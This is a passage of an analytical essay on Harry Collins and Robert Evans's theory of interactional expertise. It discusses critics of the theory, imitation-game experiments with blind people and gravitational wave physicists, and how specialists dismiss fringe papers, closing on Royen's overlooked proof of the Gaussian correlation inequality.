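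They also have a good reply on the sheep farmers, whom Plaisance and Kennedy cite as an early case that interactional expertise was meant to cover. The farmers were not fluent in radiation science, and their claim to be heard rested on their skill with sheep. Most citizens who improve a technical decision bring a new contributory expertise, so they can be included without loosening the definition of interactional expertise.

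The AIDS treatment activists are a harder case. Collins and Evans credit much of the activists' success to their having learned to talk with researchers. Steven Epstein, whose history of the movement they rely on, has said that this skill mattered less than they suppose, and he also emphasises political pressure. Collins and colleagues agree that the trials would not have changed without that pressure, but maintain that the change itself, to the design of the trials, was technical.

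Mads Goddiksen (2014) asked what separates contributory from interactional expertise. If a sociologist talking with physicists makes a suggestion that solves their problem, has the sociologist become a contributory expert? Goddiksen first proposed that contributory experts are those whose work helps a field to progress. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte point out that scientists on opposite sides of a dispute often accuse each other of damaging the field, although both sides are plainly expert. They prefer Goddiksen's other proposal, that a contributory expert can make the kind of contribution that earns authorship of a paper. Even this criterion might include some people whose expertise is mainly interactional, such as managers of large projects.

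Goddiksen also argued that students gain some interactional expertise from courses and teaching assistants, with little contact with researchers, and could in principle gain a basic level of it from primary sources alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept that students can learn the tricks of solving textbook problems from one another or by persistence, and some bodily skills by imitation. But they argue that students cannot get collective tacit knowledge that way, because it belongs to a social group and people acquire it only by living or talking within that group. This knowledge includes which problems matter and which papers are out of date. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte think that Collins would be more likely than a partly trained physics student to recognise a problem worth working on, though perhaps not its solution.

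Part of this reply is true by definition. If collective tacit knowledge is whatever people can get only by immersion in a group, a student who stays outside the group cannot have it. The substantive claim is that judging a field's papers and problems depends on such knowledge. Specialists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper for reasons that its text did not reveal, which supports this claim. Goddiksen could still say that a student with limited command of the language has some interactional expertise. Collins and Evans grant that interactional expertise comes in degrees, but say that students learn the classroom language of science, which differs from the language of research.

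### Parents and the MMR vaccine

Because interactional expertise comes in degrees, its definition needs a lower limit. Collins and Evans set one using the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because they believed it caused autism. These parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, and some had seen their own child develop symptoms shortly after the injection. Newspapers and some social scientists took their side. Collins and Evans use the case to argue that engagement with an issue is not enough for expertise.

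Collins and Evans say that it is not enough. The parents had not spent time in the spoken discussions of vaccine researchers, so they could not tell which papers specialists took seriously and which they had discarded. Their experience was also the wrong kind for the question. A hill farmer sees how many sheep behave over many years, but a parent sees what happened to one child and cannot tell from this whether autism is more common among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children.

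Brian Wynne, whose study of the sheep farmers had greatly strengthened the case for uncertified experts, thought that the parents were right to demand more research on MMR. Collins and Evans answer that money for research is scarce, and that there was no more evidence against MMR than against anything else. Their own scheme leaves some room for Wynne's view, because Collins and colleagues list calls for further research among the ways citizens can respond politically to expert advice. Parents could therefore ask for more studies as citizens with a stake in the answer, without claiming to know what the studies would find.

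To keep the lower limit in place, Collins and Evans offer four tests for anyone who claims interactional expertise:

1. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imaginary one limited to the technical substance of the field? If not, do the likely failures undermine what the person wants to say?
2. How long has the person spent in the talk of the field's core group? Collins spent about ten years, and most fieldworkers spend one or two.
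3. Does the proposed definition ever exclude anyone, and would it exclude the MMR parents?
4. Does the person know, without having to be told, which publications in the field are credible?

The tests vary in strength. The first, in its imaginary form, relies on people to judge their own fluency, yet Collins and Evans complain that anti-vaccination campaigners wrongly believe they understand a field. The third examines a definition and assumes that the parents should be excluded, so it cannot convince anyone who disagrees about them. The fourth is the most useful because an outsider could check the answers with specialists. It shows whether people know what specialists believe, but a test of fluency probably cannot show whether those beliefs are right.

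Passing the tests would not settle whether someone should have a say in a field's technical decisions. Collins and Evans think some people who are fluent in a field should be kept out because their knowledge is out of date. They name Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two eminent scientists whose views contributed to Thabo Mbeki's refusal of AZT.

### Borderline cases

Collins and colleagues admit that they have never fixed the boundary between contributory and interactional expertise, and literary criticism is one of their unsolved cases. Doing physics is easy to distinguish from talking about it. But a literary critic's work consists largely of talking and writing about books, so being fluent in the language of criticism seems to be the same as being able to do it. One could say that critics have contributory expertise in criticism and interactional expertise in writing novels, but this still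 doesn't separate language from practice within criticism.

Peer reviewers and members of scientific committees are also hard to classify, because they draw mainly on interactional expertise but clearly affect the technical work. It is unclear, too, whether managers of scientific projects are special interactional experts or contributory experts from another field.

Collins and colleagues call such problems philosophically irritating but see no serious practical harm in them. That seems right for a project manager, whose authority comes with the post. It is less convincing in court, where Collins and Evans hope the concept will give more credibility to sociologists who testify about forensic science. An opposing lawyer could reasonably ask what kind of expert the witness was, and how anyone had checked.

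## Whether talk alone can give a practitioner's understanding

Collins and Evans call the strong interactional hypothesis a bold conjecture. It holds that talk alone can in principle make someone a practitioner's equal in any test of language. The philosopher Karl Popper used "bold conjecture" for a claim that goes well beyond the evidence and so invites people to test it. Collins claims, for example, that a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player through long and intensive discussion with tennis players. By understanding he means what the person can show in conversation, and he does not think talk could teach anyone to serve.

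The argument has four steps:

1. A group's language and its practices develop together.
2. By the separation principle, an individual can have the language without the practices, although the group cannot.
3. Enough time in the group's talk gives that individual the practitioners' understanding, because talk passes on tacit knowledge as well as facts.
4. A test made only of language can show whether the individual has that understanding.

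### Lions, chairs and bodies

Collins's main opponent was Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who argued in 1967 that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. Dreyfus thought people become experts through bodily practice, while Collins thought they do so by joining a group. They agreed that a group's way of life shapes its language. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so a community of talking lions would not have our idea of a chair.

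They disagreed about a single lion living among people. Collins imagined a cub that could talk and grew up in human society. He thought it would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, although it could never sit on one, because it would be talking with people who could. In his 2004 paper he named the two ideas involved. The social embodiment thesis, which he accepts, is that a group's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. The individual embodiment thesis, which he rejects, is that each speaker needs a body of that kind.

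The lion example only illustrates the distinction. Collins's argument from the division of labour supports it better. Specialists already understand most of one another's work through talk, and a newcomer to gravitational wave physics learns only one or two of its many crafts. An outsider who learns only the talk lacks just those one or two, and so is, as Collins puts it, "not much worse off than the novice".

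The argument is weaker on whether someone with no craft could do as well as someone with one. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who argued on Dreyfus's side, suggested that people extrapolate from things they have physically done to things they haven't. On his account, a mirror designer who has spent months tracing faults in delicate equipment could draw on that experience to understand a laser fault, which the outsider could not do. Collins replied that the idea needs a limit, because if any bodily experience were enough, practising one thing would let a person understand everything, and the outsider could extrapolate too. Both sides tried to work out how much bodily experience a person needs from the case of a woman who had very little.

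### Madeleine

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind and had been almost totally disabled from birth, but spoke completely fluently. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used her case against Dreyfus. If she could learn to talk without normal use of her body, Lenat argued, a computer might not need a body either. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

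Dreyfus and Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could build her understanding on that. Selinger and Mix added that Collins misunderstood embodiment, and that his sociological perspective made the mistake worse. Collins replied that Selinger's answer gives him most of what he wants. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017), he doubts that intelligence requires even a vestigial body. If it does, he says, a person with very little bodily ability can still learn everything practical from conversation.

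Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied the steel-company interpreters discussed earlier, made a more detailed objection with his colleague Lima in 2016. They pointed out that Madeleine was a daughter and a friend, that other people fed, washed and carried her, and that she had enough of a body to feel loved, hated, sad or happy. In their view, she could ask for water or thank someone because she had needs and relationships of her own, so she had learned language by living among people as well as by listening to them.

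Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, conceded that this meant they could no longer cite Madeleine in support of the minimal embodiment thesis, which holds that an individual needs no more of a body than it takes to process speech. But they thought Ribeiro and Lima's description supported their own argument, because Madeleine, as described there, took part in other people's lives by listening and giving her opinion. They asked where she could have got her understanding of those lives if not from conversation.

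Language did take Madeleine well beyond her own experience, but nobody compared her answers with those of practitioners, so her case does not establish that she understood their practices as well as they did. Collins and Evans also warn that Sacks's account of her is not a reliable basis for the hypothesis, since he wrote it for a different purpose.

Collins has since partly conceded the point about bodies. He now argues that Madeleine could learn human language because she had a human brain, which evolved together with the human body. Cats and dogs grow up in households full of talk and never learn to speak. So he thinks the body matters at the level of the species, although an individual with a very unusual body can still learn the language.

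He also accepts that an individual's early development matters. Children who grow up without language never become fluent, because the relevant part of the brain has not developed in infancy. By analogy, Collins allows that a person with certain disabilities from birth might never understand some aspects of tennis, however much they talked about it. He suggests limiting claims about interactional expertise to people who have been unable to take part in a practice since early in life, rather than since birth. Collins and Evans likewise say that the strong interactional hypothesis needs modification to account for congenital conditions that affect the brain. Collins's proposed limit would exclude Madeleine and the imagined tennis expert, who were both disabled from birth.

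### Seeing the work and hearing about it

Ribeiro also questioned whether talk is enough even for people with ordinary bodies. Collins and Evans had supervised his doctorate, and he had worked on their early experiments before spending a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley. In 2013, drawing on his fieldwork with novices learning to operate mining equipment, he distinguished three kinds of immersion. In linguistic socialisation, people only talk with practitioners. In physical contiguity, they are also close enough to see the work. In physical immersion, they do the work themselves.

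Ribeiro and Lima argued that the kind of immersion determines how well a person understands a practice. They also said there was "not a single example" of someone who had gained interactional expertise from talk alone. Collins himself had spent years visiting the places where physicists built and ran their detectors.

Part of Ribeiro and Lima's evidence came from trainees, who found it helpful to visit the site where they would later work. Collins and Evans replied that anyone would expect this, because people who are closer to the work usually hear more of the talk. They also pointed out in 2016 that the training programmes were not meant to produce fluency through talk alone, so the trainees' progress doesn't show how far longer and more intensive conversation would have taken them. In their view, Ribeiro and Lima had shown that seeing the work is an efficient way to learn its language,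 but not that it is the only way.

Collins and Evans then asked what being close to the work adds. A visitor to a gravitational wave detector sees miles of concrete covers, long tubes wrapped in yellow insulation, and scientists watching screens. A visitor can't learn from these sights how the instrument detects anything. Collins had been to all the sites, but says that for most purposes he might as well have been a tourist. He valued the visits mainly because they brought him near people he needed to talk to and gave him something to chat about with other physicists.

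Collins remembers one visit that did teach him some physics. TAMA, a detector in Tokyo, had unexplained noise, which many physicists blamed on light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager Gary Sanders told Collins that scattered light was causing TAMA's noise. Collins described the shaking and convinced him otherwise. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but he and Evans say it makes no difference, because Sanders certainly had not shaken it and still changed his mind.

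The story shows that talk can pass on the result of a practical test. But Sanders was managing the construction of the same kind of instrument, so his own experience may have helped him see what the shaking implied. Someone who had never been near a beam tube might have believed Collins without understanding why the shaking settled the matter.

Another of their examples is Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a neutrino detector that occupies a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. Halzen had never been to the South Pole. He had often visited the Wisconsin laboratory where engineers were building the components, but he said he went to talk to them and had no need to be near the apparatus. Collins and Evans admit that this anecdote may not be decisive.

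Collins and Evans acknowledge that the strong interactional hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove. If someone fails a test, researchers have to show that the person had every opportunity to become fluent, and if someone passes, researchers have to show that the person learned only from talk. The first requirement means that almost any failure can be explained without giving up the hypothesis. Collins once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors, materials without a regular crystal structure, by immersing himself in its specialists' talk. He failed, which he attributes to his own lack of capacity. A critic could equally conclude that some fields require more than talk.

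### How the imitation game works

The imitation game comes from a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman, one of whom is pretending to be the other sex. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed putting a computer in the pretender's place, as a test of machine intelligence. The Cardiff researchers went back to using people as the pretenders.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, describe how the Cardiff version works when the subject is blindness:

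1. Researchers recruit a blind judge, a second blind person called the non-pretender, and a sighted person called the pretender. They seat the three apart.
2. The judge makes up a question and sends it to the other two as a text message.
3. The non-pretender answers naturally. The pretender answers as if blind.
4. The judge compares the answers and asks more questions, typically six to eight altogether.
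5. The judge decides which of the two is really blind, says how confident they are and gives their reasons.
6. In other games the researchers swap the groups, so that a blind pretender tries to pass as sighted before a sighted judge.

If a pretender's answers are as good as a member's, the judge can only guess, and will be right about half the time. Collins and Evans predict that pretenders will do better if they have spent more time in conversation with the other group. They test this by comparing the two versions of the game.

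The comparison is necessary because a judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pretender's fluency, such as asking poor questions. In the late 1980s Collins tried to show that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women, but he found no difference. Collins and Evans now think those early games were too crude to detect a small difference. With an improved design, they found that both male and female judges spotted the pretender more often than chance would predict.

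### Colour blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

The first experiments that Collins and Evans designed to test interactional expertise involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a note when they hear it. In both cases one group lives surrounded by the other's talk. Colour-blind people hear others describe things by colour all their lives, but people with normal colour vision rarely hear what the world is like for someone who is colour-blind. Collins and Evans therefore expected colour-blind people to pass as people with normal colour vision, and people with perfect pitch to pass as people without it, more easily than the reverse.

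In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Martin Hall reported results that fitted these predictions. People who were well socialised in a group's language could pass as full members in conversation, and others could not. The experiments had few participants. The perfect-pitch game is also a weak test of the strong interactional hypothesis, because a person with perfect pitch who passes as someone without it is only pretending to lack an ability. The colour-blind players had a harder task, since they had to talk convincingly about differences they could not see.

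In 2007 Collins and Evans tested the hypothesis on blind people, expecting it to fail, and were surprised when it did not. According to Collins, blind people passed as sighted in 86 per cent of cases, while sighted people passed as blind in 13 per cent.

The blind participants had lost their sight in their early years, and the researchers told judges to ask only about adult life. One judge asked how accurately a person could judge the flight of a tennis ball, for example whether they could tell a ball that touched the line from one a millimetre or two outside it. The blind pretender replied that a player is often badly placed to judge because they are not usually looking along the line, and that even a line judge could not see a difference of one millimetre.

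The answer is good, and watching tennis as an adult cannot explain it. Collins and Evans argue that a small child would not have come across tennis, or millimetres, before going blind, though they admit that the experiment may not be perfect. The answer also depends partly on reasoning that needs only a general knowledge of distances and angles, and it does not require the detailed understanding of the game that the tennis example is meant to show.

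Ribeiro and Lima attributed the results more to the judges than to the pretenders. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly suppose they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights and catch a pretender who gives that answer. People with normal colour vision have never had to think about what is distinctive about their experience, so they struggle to think of a revealing question. By the same reasoning, blind people might pass as sighted partly because sighted judges ask poor questions.

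Collins and Evans answered that a colour-blind judge who knows what other people believe about colour blindness must have learned it by talking with them, which is interactional expertise. They added that a pretender has to give even a poor judge plausible answers. Both points are reasonable, but Collins and Evans now agree that the judge, the pretender and the non-pretender all affect the outcome. So the 86 per cent does not directly measure how much blind people understand about sight.

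Arsal and colleagues also criticised the Cardiff researchers for letting some people play several roles but analysing the results as if they were independent. In their own version, they asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then read the descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people who had little contact with blind people. Everyone answered the same question, so the results did not depend on the judges' ability to think of good questions.

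Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion in the group that has it. Seven of their eight blind participants had been blind from birth, and Collins had come to exclude such people from his claims. But blind people also cross streets, so the study tested whether they could describe how sighted people do something they do themselves. It did not test whether they understood a practice they knew only from talk.

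The Cardiff group later played the game on a larger scale, with a European Research Council grant from 2011 to 2016, according to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game*. The group ran around 200 games in various countries, on topics such as religion and sexuality. In South Africa they found that white people understood black people much better than black people understood white people, although others had argued the opposite about the United States. Collins suggested that changing power relations might be the reason. The result does not fit easily with the simple idea that the less powerful group understands the other better because it has had to listen more.

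### Collins as a gravitational wave physicist

The best-known imitation game tested one person, Collins. A gravitational wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and another gravitational wave physicist through a go-between, who hid which was which. The organisers sent both sets of answers to nine other gravitational wave physicists, who knew that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion that it was a hoax, because he was showing what he really understood.

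The two votes for Collins are too few to show that he was more convincing than the physicist. The more important result is that the other seven specialists could not choose. But all nine judged the same two sets of answers, so the outcome depended on one physicist's performance as well as on Collins's. Collins would have been harder to spot if the physicist's answers were weak.

The rules also made the test easier for Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Leaving out personal questions is reasonable, since they would have revealed his past without testing his understanding. Editing for style is harder to defend, because a physicist's choice of words may be part of speaking the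 language fluently.

The ban on mathematics is the most serious limitation. The Physics World reviewer objected that a single mathematical problem would have exposed a sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not calculate when they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals, and that many do not need mathematics at all. The reviewer found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

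Whether the ban on calculation matters for the strong interactional hypothesis depends on what counts as language. If calculating is a practice of physics, like building a mirror, it was fair to exclude it. If equations are part of how physicists talk to one another, the hypothesis covers them, and Collins, who says he could not do a calculation, would have failed a test that included them. Either way, his pass shows that he could discuss the non-mathematical side of the field in writing well enough to satisfy specialists.

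Collins's experiment is the better evidence that an outsider can reach a high level, but it does not show that he learned from talk alone, since he had been to the detector sites. The blind participants are the better evidence that people can learn without seeing, because as adults they could not have watched the things they described. Their questions, though, were about everyday life and not a technical specialty. Neither experiment tested both claims in the same person.

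### The second test

By 2015 Collins had had less contact with the physicists for about a decade, and he wanted to know whether his expertise had faded. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. One asked whether physicists could separate the overlapping signals from two pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. Another asked which sources of noise they could reduce by cooling a detector and building it underground.

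This time Collins included other groups for comparison. He answered the questions, as did three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored the answers in random order, giving each from one point ("does not know" the physics) to four points ("knows" it), for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the totals that each group of markers gave, averaged where a group had more than one member.

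| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

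The specialists gave Collins 25 points, close to the 27 they gave their colleagues and well above the 19 they gave the astronomers and astrophysicists. This is better evidence than the 2006 vote because it shows the questions could separate specialists from other scientists. It also suggests that general training in physics was not enough to answer them. The best of the astronomers and astrophysicists had relied on seminars by gravitational wave physicists, papers read for committees and semi-popular articles.

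The test was still very small, and its result became less clear when Collins later asked two more people, a theoretical optical physicist and a particle physicist from another university, to mark the answers. One of them gave the gravitational wave physicists 25 points but gave Collins only 19, about the same as the non-specialists. The other gave every group between 17 and 19. Collins found the first set of marks puzzling and wondered whether style had played a part. It may have, but the marker who gave them was the only outside physicist who could pick out the specialists, and that marker scored Collins like a non-specialist.

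Collins's own marking showed that his knowledge had gone out of date. He gave himself 28 points and the physicists 23, partly because he thought they had got the question about building underground wrong. He believed the main reason to build there was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind, which moves air of varying density past the mirrors. After many enquiries he learned that physicists now considered this effect small and were more concerned about tiny ripples that seismic noise makes in the ground. A detector would have to go much deeper to avoid these ripples.

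His answer would have been correct ten years earlier. In one way this supports his claim to have had real expertise, since a physicist who left the field when he did might have made the same mistake. He thought he could fill such technical gaps with a short conversation or a few emails. He was more worried that many new people had joined the field and he no longer knew how seriously to take what each of them said. The eight questions did not test this knowledge.

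## Judging experts by social knowledge

Collins needed years of conversation before he could discuss gravitational waves with physicists. Few people can spend that long on a subject they have to decide about, so most judge the speakers instead. For example, a resident who decides that a water company has lied before might conclude that its water is unsafe. Collins and Weinel (2011), in *Transmuted Expertise*, call this use of social knowledge to reach technical conclusions "transmuted expertise".

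Inferring whether a claim is true from who makes it is never certain, since liars sometimes tell the truth and honest people make mistakes. How reliable the inference is depends mostly on how well the judge knows the experts and how they work.

### Ubiquitous discrimination

Ubiquitous discrimination requires only what people learn by growing up in a society. People use it when they put their savings in a bank instead of handing them to a stranger in the street. They often judge experts this way, by reading their demeanour and noticing whether they change their story.

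Collins and colleagues consider ubiquitous discrimination, which is judging experts by ordinary social knowledge, too unreliable to count as a contribution to the technical phase of a decision, though it often affects the politics. The chairman who presented the 1984 crash test of the nuclear flask made a poor impression with his baggy suit and told-you-so manner, but he wore the same suit when he had nothing to gloss over. Richard Nixon's dark jowls and sweating made people distrust him, and Watergate proved them right, but he looked no different when he made his historic visit to China.

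The best successes of judging experts by social knowledge have little to do with demeanour. Scientists who explain why they believe in the 1969 Moon landing tend to mention how the dust settled, or the loss of radio contact while the capsule was behind the Moon, but NASA could have faked both. Even space experts could not be sure of such evidence from a distance. The first Soviet spacewalk, in 1965, was shown on television, but the American astronaut David Scott still wondered what proof there was that the man had really gone outside. Collins and Evans think it is better evidence for the Moon landing that so large a hoax would have leaked, and that the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose one, said nothing. Anyone who knows a little about governments and the Cold War can follow that argument.

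Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place at room temperature, is a similar case. One of its founders, Martin Fleischmann, was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an excellent record, so anyone going by credentials would have backed him. By about the end of the 1990s, people who knew only what they had seen in the news could tell that scientists had tried the idea and given it up. That judgment depended on journalists reporting scientific opinion fairly, which British journalists failed to do during the MMR scare.

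### Local discrimination

Local discrimination requires specific knowledge of the experts' conduct or circumstances, usually gained by living or working near them. After the secrecy about the 1957 fire, people around Sellafield had good reason to distrust new reassurances, even if they knew no radiochemistry.

The plant's record gave the residents reason to disregard the reassurances, but not to believe the opposite, because an institution that has hidden one accident may be right about the next. Collins and colleagues likewise see the residents' distrust as closer to a political response to expert advice than to a contribution to knowledge about radiation.

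Whistle-blowers can contribute more. A worker who finds that colleagues have been inventing measurements can recognise dishonest or careless work without understanding what the measurements were for. Once the worker makes it public, specialists may have to leave those data out of the argument. Journalists have had a similar effect by finding that tobacco or oil companies were paying certain scientists. Specialists still have to decide how much a revelation matters. Collins and colleagues give the example of "Climategate", the release of climate researchers' private emails, which some people presented as whistle-blowing. They think the affair revealed more about the public's poor understanding of science than about climate science.

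### Sociological discrimination

Sociological discrimination requires knowledge of how scientists conduct and end disputes, and some familiarity with the field. Someone with both can sometimes show that a controversy the public thinks is still open has ended among specialists.

Weinel did this for AZT, the drug that Thabo Mbeki refused to provide. A search of the medical database PubMed turned up one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Hundreds of others mentioned risks but judged the benefits of protecting babies to be greater. The one critical paper appeared in 1999 in a journal with a history of publishing fringe research. It relied mostly on work from the 1980s and early 1990s, and the reviews of AZT's safety published in 2000 ignored it. Its main authors supported the claim that nobody had proved HIV exists, although none of them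 had done substantial research on the virus. These facts are good evidence of what specialists thought of the dispute, though they don't show what AZT does in the body.

Part of this work looks mechanical, and a patient outsider could do some of it. But Collins and colleagues argue that counting citations works poorly for recent claims, and does not work at all for expertise that leaves no published record, such as that of sheep farmers.

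In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) tried to give policy-makers criteria for recognising fringe science. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. The criteria concern how a group does science, not whether its claims are right. One is whether the group exists mainly to oppose an established theory, as some societies exist to find flaws in relativity. Another is whether it prizes individual brilliance and rejects consensus altogether. A leader of one society compared science to art, saying nobody would want everyone to paint the same picture. Mainstream scientists also value originality, but they accept that colleagues have to check new ideas.

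These criteria work better on organisations than on single papers, and some cases remain hard. University parapsychologists, for example, run careful experiments, analyse them statistically and publish in peer-reviewed journals. The only criterion they meet is that other scientists lost interest after many years without a breakthrough. To apply it, an outsider must already know what other scientists think.

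### Domain-specific discrimination

Specialists also use social knowledge to judge one another. When two laboratories disagree, each can claim that the other did the experiment badly. The only direct sign that someone has done a difficult experiment well is that it gave the right result, but the laboratories disagree about what the right result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually escape it by considering who reported the result.

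In their 2007 book, Collins and Evans listed the criteria that gravitational wave physicists used on one another's results. Collins and colleagues repeated the list in 2016:

- trust in the experimenters' ability and honesty, based on having worked with them
- the experimenters' personality and intelligence
- a reputation for running a huge laboratory
- whether the scientist worked in industry or at a university
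- a history of failures
- inside information
- the style and presentation of the results
- the experimenters' psychological approach to the experiment
- the size and prestige of their university
- how well they were connected in scientific networks
- their nationality

An expert's history of failures and the experience of working with them plausibly bear on whether their result is sound. Nationality and the prestige of a university are much harder to defend as criteria but, unfortunately for outsiders, they are the ones anyone can look up.

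Domain-specific discrimination is the ability to judge experts by social knowledge as a member of their field, and to use those judgments to settle technical questions. People acquire it through socialisation in the field, so those with interactional expertise have it to some degree. Members of a field can also use it to discount credentials that impress outsiders. Collins and colleagues note that very few scientists took seriously Linus Pauling's later claims that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, even though he had won two Nobel prizes.

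### The fringe paper

In late 2010 a physicist (Collins gave him the pseudonym John Clapham) sent Collins a paper he had published in *Progress in Physics*. The paper argued that LIGO and similar detectors could never find gravitational waves. The detectors' light travels through a vacuum, and Clapham claimed that the effect they look for would appear only in a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass or a gas. If he was right, a billion-dollar international effort could not succeed. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and a physicist in the field told Collins that he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper.

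Collins emailed the paper to a dozen scientists who worked on gravitational wave detection, with a list of questions, to find out how specialists dismiss such claims (Collins 2014, *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*). He told them he was not interested in whether the argument was valid, and asked them to treat the paper as if a colleague had passed it on in everyday email. Ten replied. Five were very senior scientists who held or had held prominent posts, three were leading theorists, and two were more junior but well established.

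None of the ten had heard of the paper, and none intended to study it further. One had heard of Clapham. Two knew the journal, and both described it as an outlet for papers that could not pass ordinary review. Two said they would ask someone else's opinion.

Only one respondent said he could reject the paper at once on purely technical grounds. Years earlier he had calculated how the detectors respond to gravitational waves, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. But Collins points out that those calculations rested on premises Clapham was challenging. Most of the other reasons concerned the author, the journal and the topic. Four mentioned how often Clapham cited himself and a few papers from the same or similarly obscure journals. Several had no patience with attacks on relativity. One senior theorist had ignored such papers since the mid-1990s, and Collins remarks that most scientists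 had been ignoring them for decades.

Collins compiled eight reasons for ignoring the paper, the first from his own understanding of how science works and the other seven from the respondents. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) reports this list and uses it to argue that language models lack such judgments. Collins tried the reasons on himself to find out which ones an outsider could have used. He knew gravitational wave physics well but physics as a whole much less well.

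| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could an outsider have used it? |
|---|---|
| Training directs specialists towards some publications and away from others | No |
| Tacit aspects of the paper's style | No |
| They had never heard of the journal | Collins had not either, but did not know which journals he ought to have heard of |
| They had never heard of the author | No, for the same reason |
| They had never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | No, for the same reason |
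| The author had little record of scientific accomplishment | Only with a sense of what a good record looks like in physics |
| The same few authors filled the journal and cited one another | Perhaps, but it is hard to say how much is too much |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, a dispute long past its "sell-by date" | Collins recognised this, but thought less expert readers would not |

The seventh reason looks the easiest to turn into a rule, but one respondent pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious red flags.

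Collins may have been slightly too pessimistic about outsiders. A persistent reader could have found the journal's manifesto, which accuses mainstream editors of censoring and blacklisting dissenters. Collins doubted that such a reader would know what to make of it, but the 2017 criteria offer some guidance by treating opposition to the mainstream as a warning sign. Collins and colleagues also report that arXiv's automatic filter would have flagged Clapham's paper, although it passed Weber's 1996 paper.

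A greater weakness is that Collins did not also send out a sound paper by an unknown author in an obscure journal for comparison. The replies therefore cannot show whether the physicists' reasons separate bad work from good work that merely looks odd. The physicists knew that they might dismiss good work. One mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein, and another said it would take an enormous effort to find out whether Clapham had seen something that everyone else had missed. A third had downloaded about 800 papers that he had not yet read.

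Collins takes no position on whether Clapham was right, and thinks policymakers need not wait for an answer. He suggests that even Clapham, if he had to choose a policy without knowing whose side he would be on, would agree that a paper received this way should not change the direction of the research.

### A correct proof that specialists ignored

A case from statistics comes close to the missing comparison. The Gaussian correlation inequality can be explained with darts that land in a bell curve around a target. Take two convex shapes, such as a circle and a rectangle, that are both symmetrical about the target. The inequality says that the chance of hitting both shapes with one dart is at least the chance of hitting the first multiplied by the chance of hitting the second:

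P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B)

The statistician Olive Dunn conjectured a version of it in 1959, and the general form dates from 1972. Experts then failed for decades to prove it.

Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) tells how Thomas Royen, a little-known retired statistician in Germany, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in July 2014. He defined a function of how strongly the variables are correlated. With no correlation, it equals the product of the two events' separate probabilities, and with full correlation, it equals the probability of both events together. Royen showed that the function always rises as the correlation increases, which proves the inequality. The proof took a few pages and used only classical techniques.

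Most of the reasons on Collins's list would have counted against Royen. Few experts knew of him. He typed the paper in Microsoft Word because he did not know LaTeX, the software mathematicians normally use. He avoided the slow review of the leading journals and published in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which most experts had never heard of and which listed him as an editor. False proofs of the inequality had also appeared repeatedly. In 2015 the mathematician Bo'az Klartag received three claimed proofs in one email, found a mistake in one and set the other two, including Royen's, aside for lack of time.

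Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years, read the proof and knew at once that it was right. He told colleagues and helped Royen retype the paper, but other experts seemed dismissive. In December 2015 Rafał Latała and his student Dariusz Matlak published a reorganised version of the proof, and the news began to spread. Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician who worked 65 miles from Royen's former university, did not hear of the proof until July 2016.

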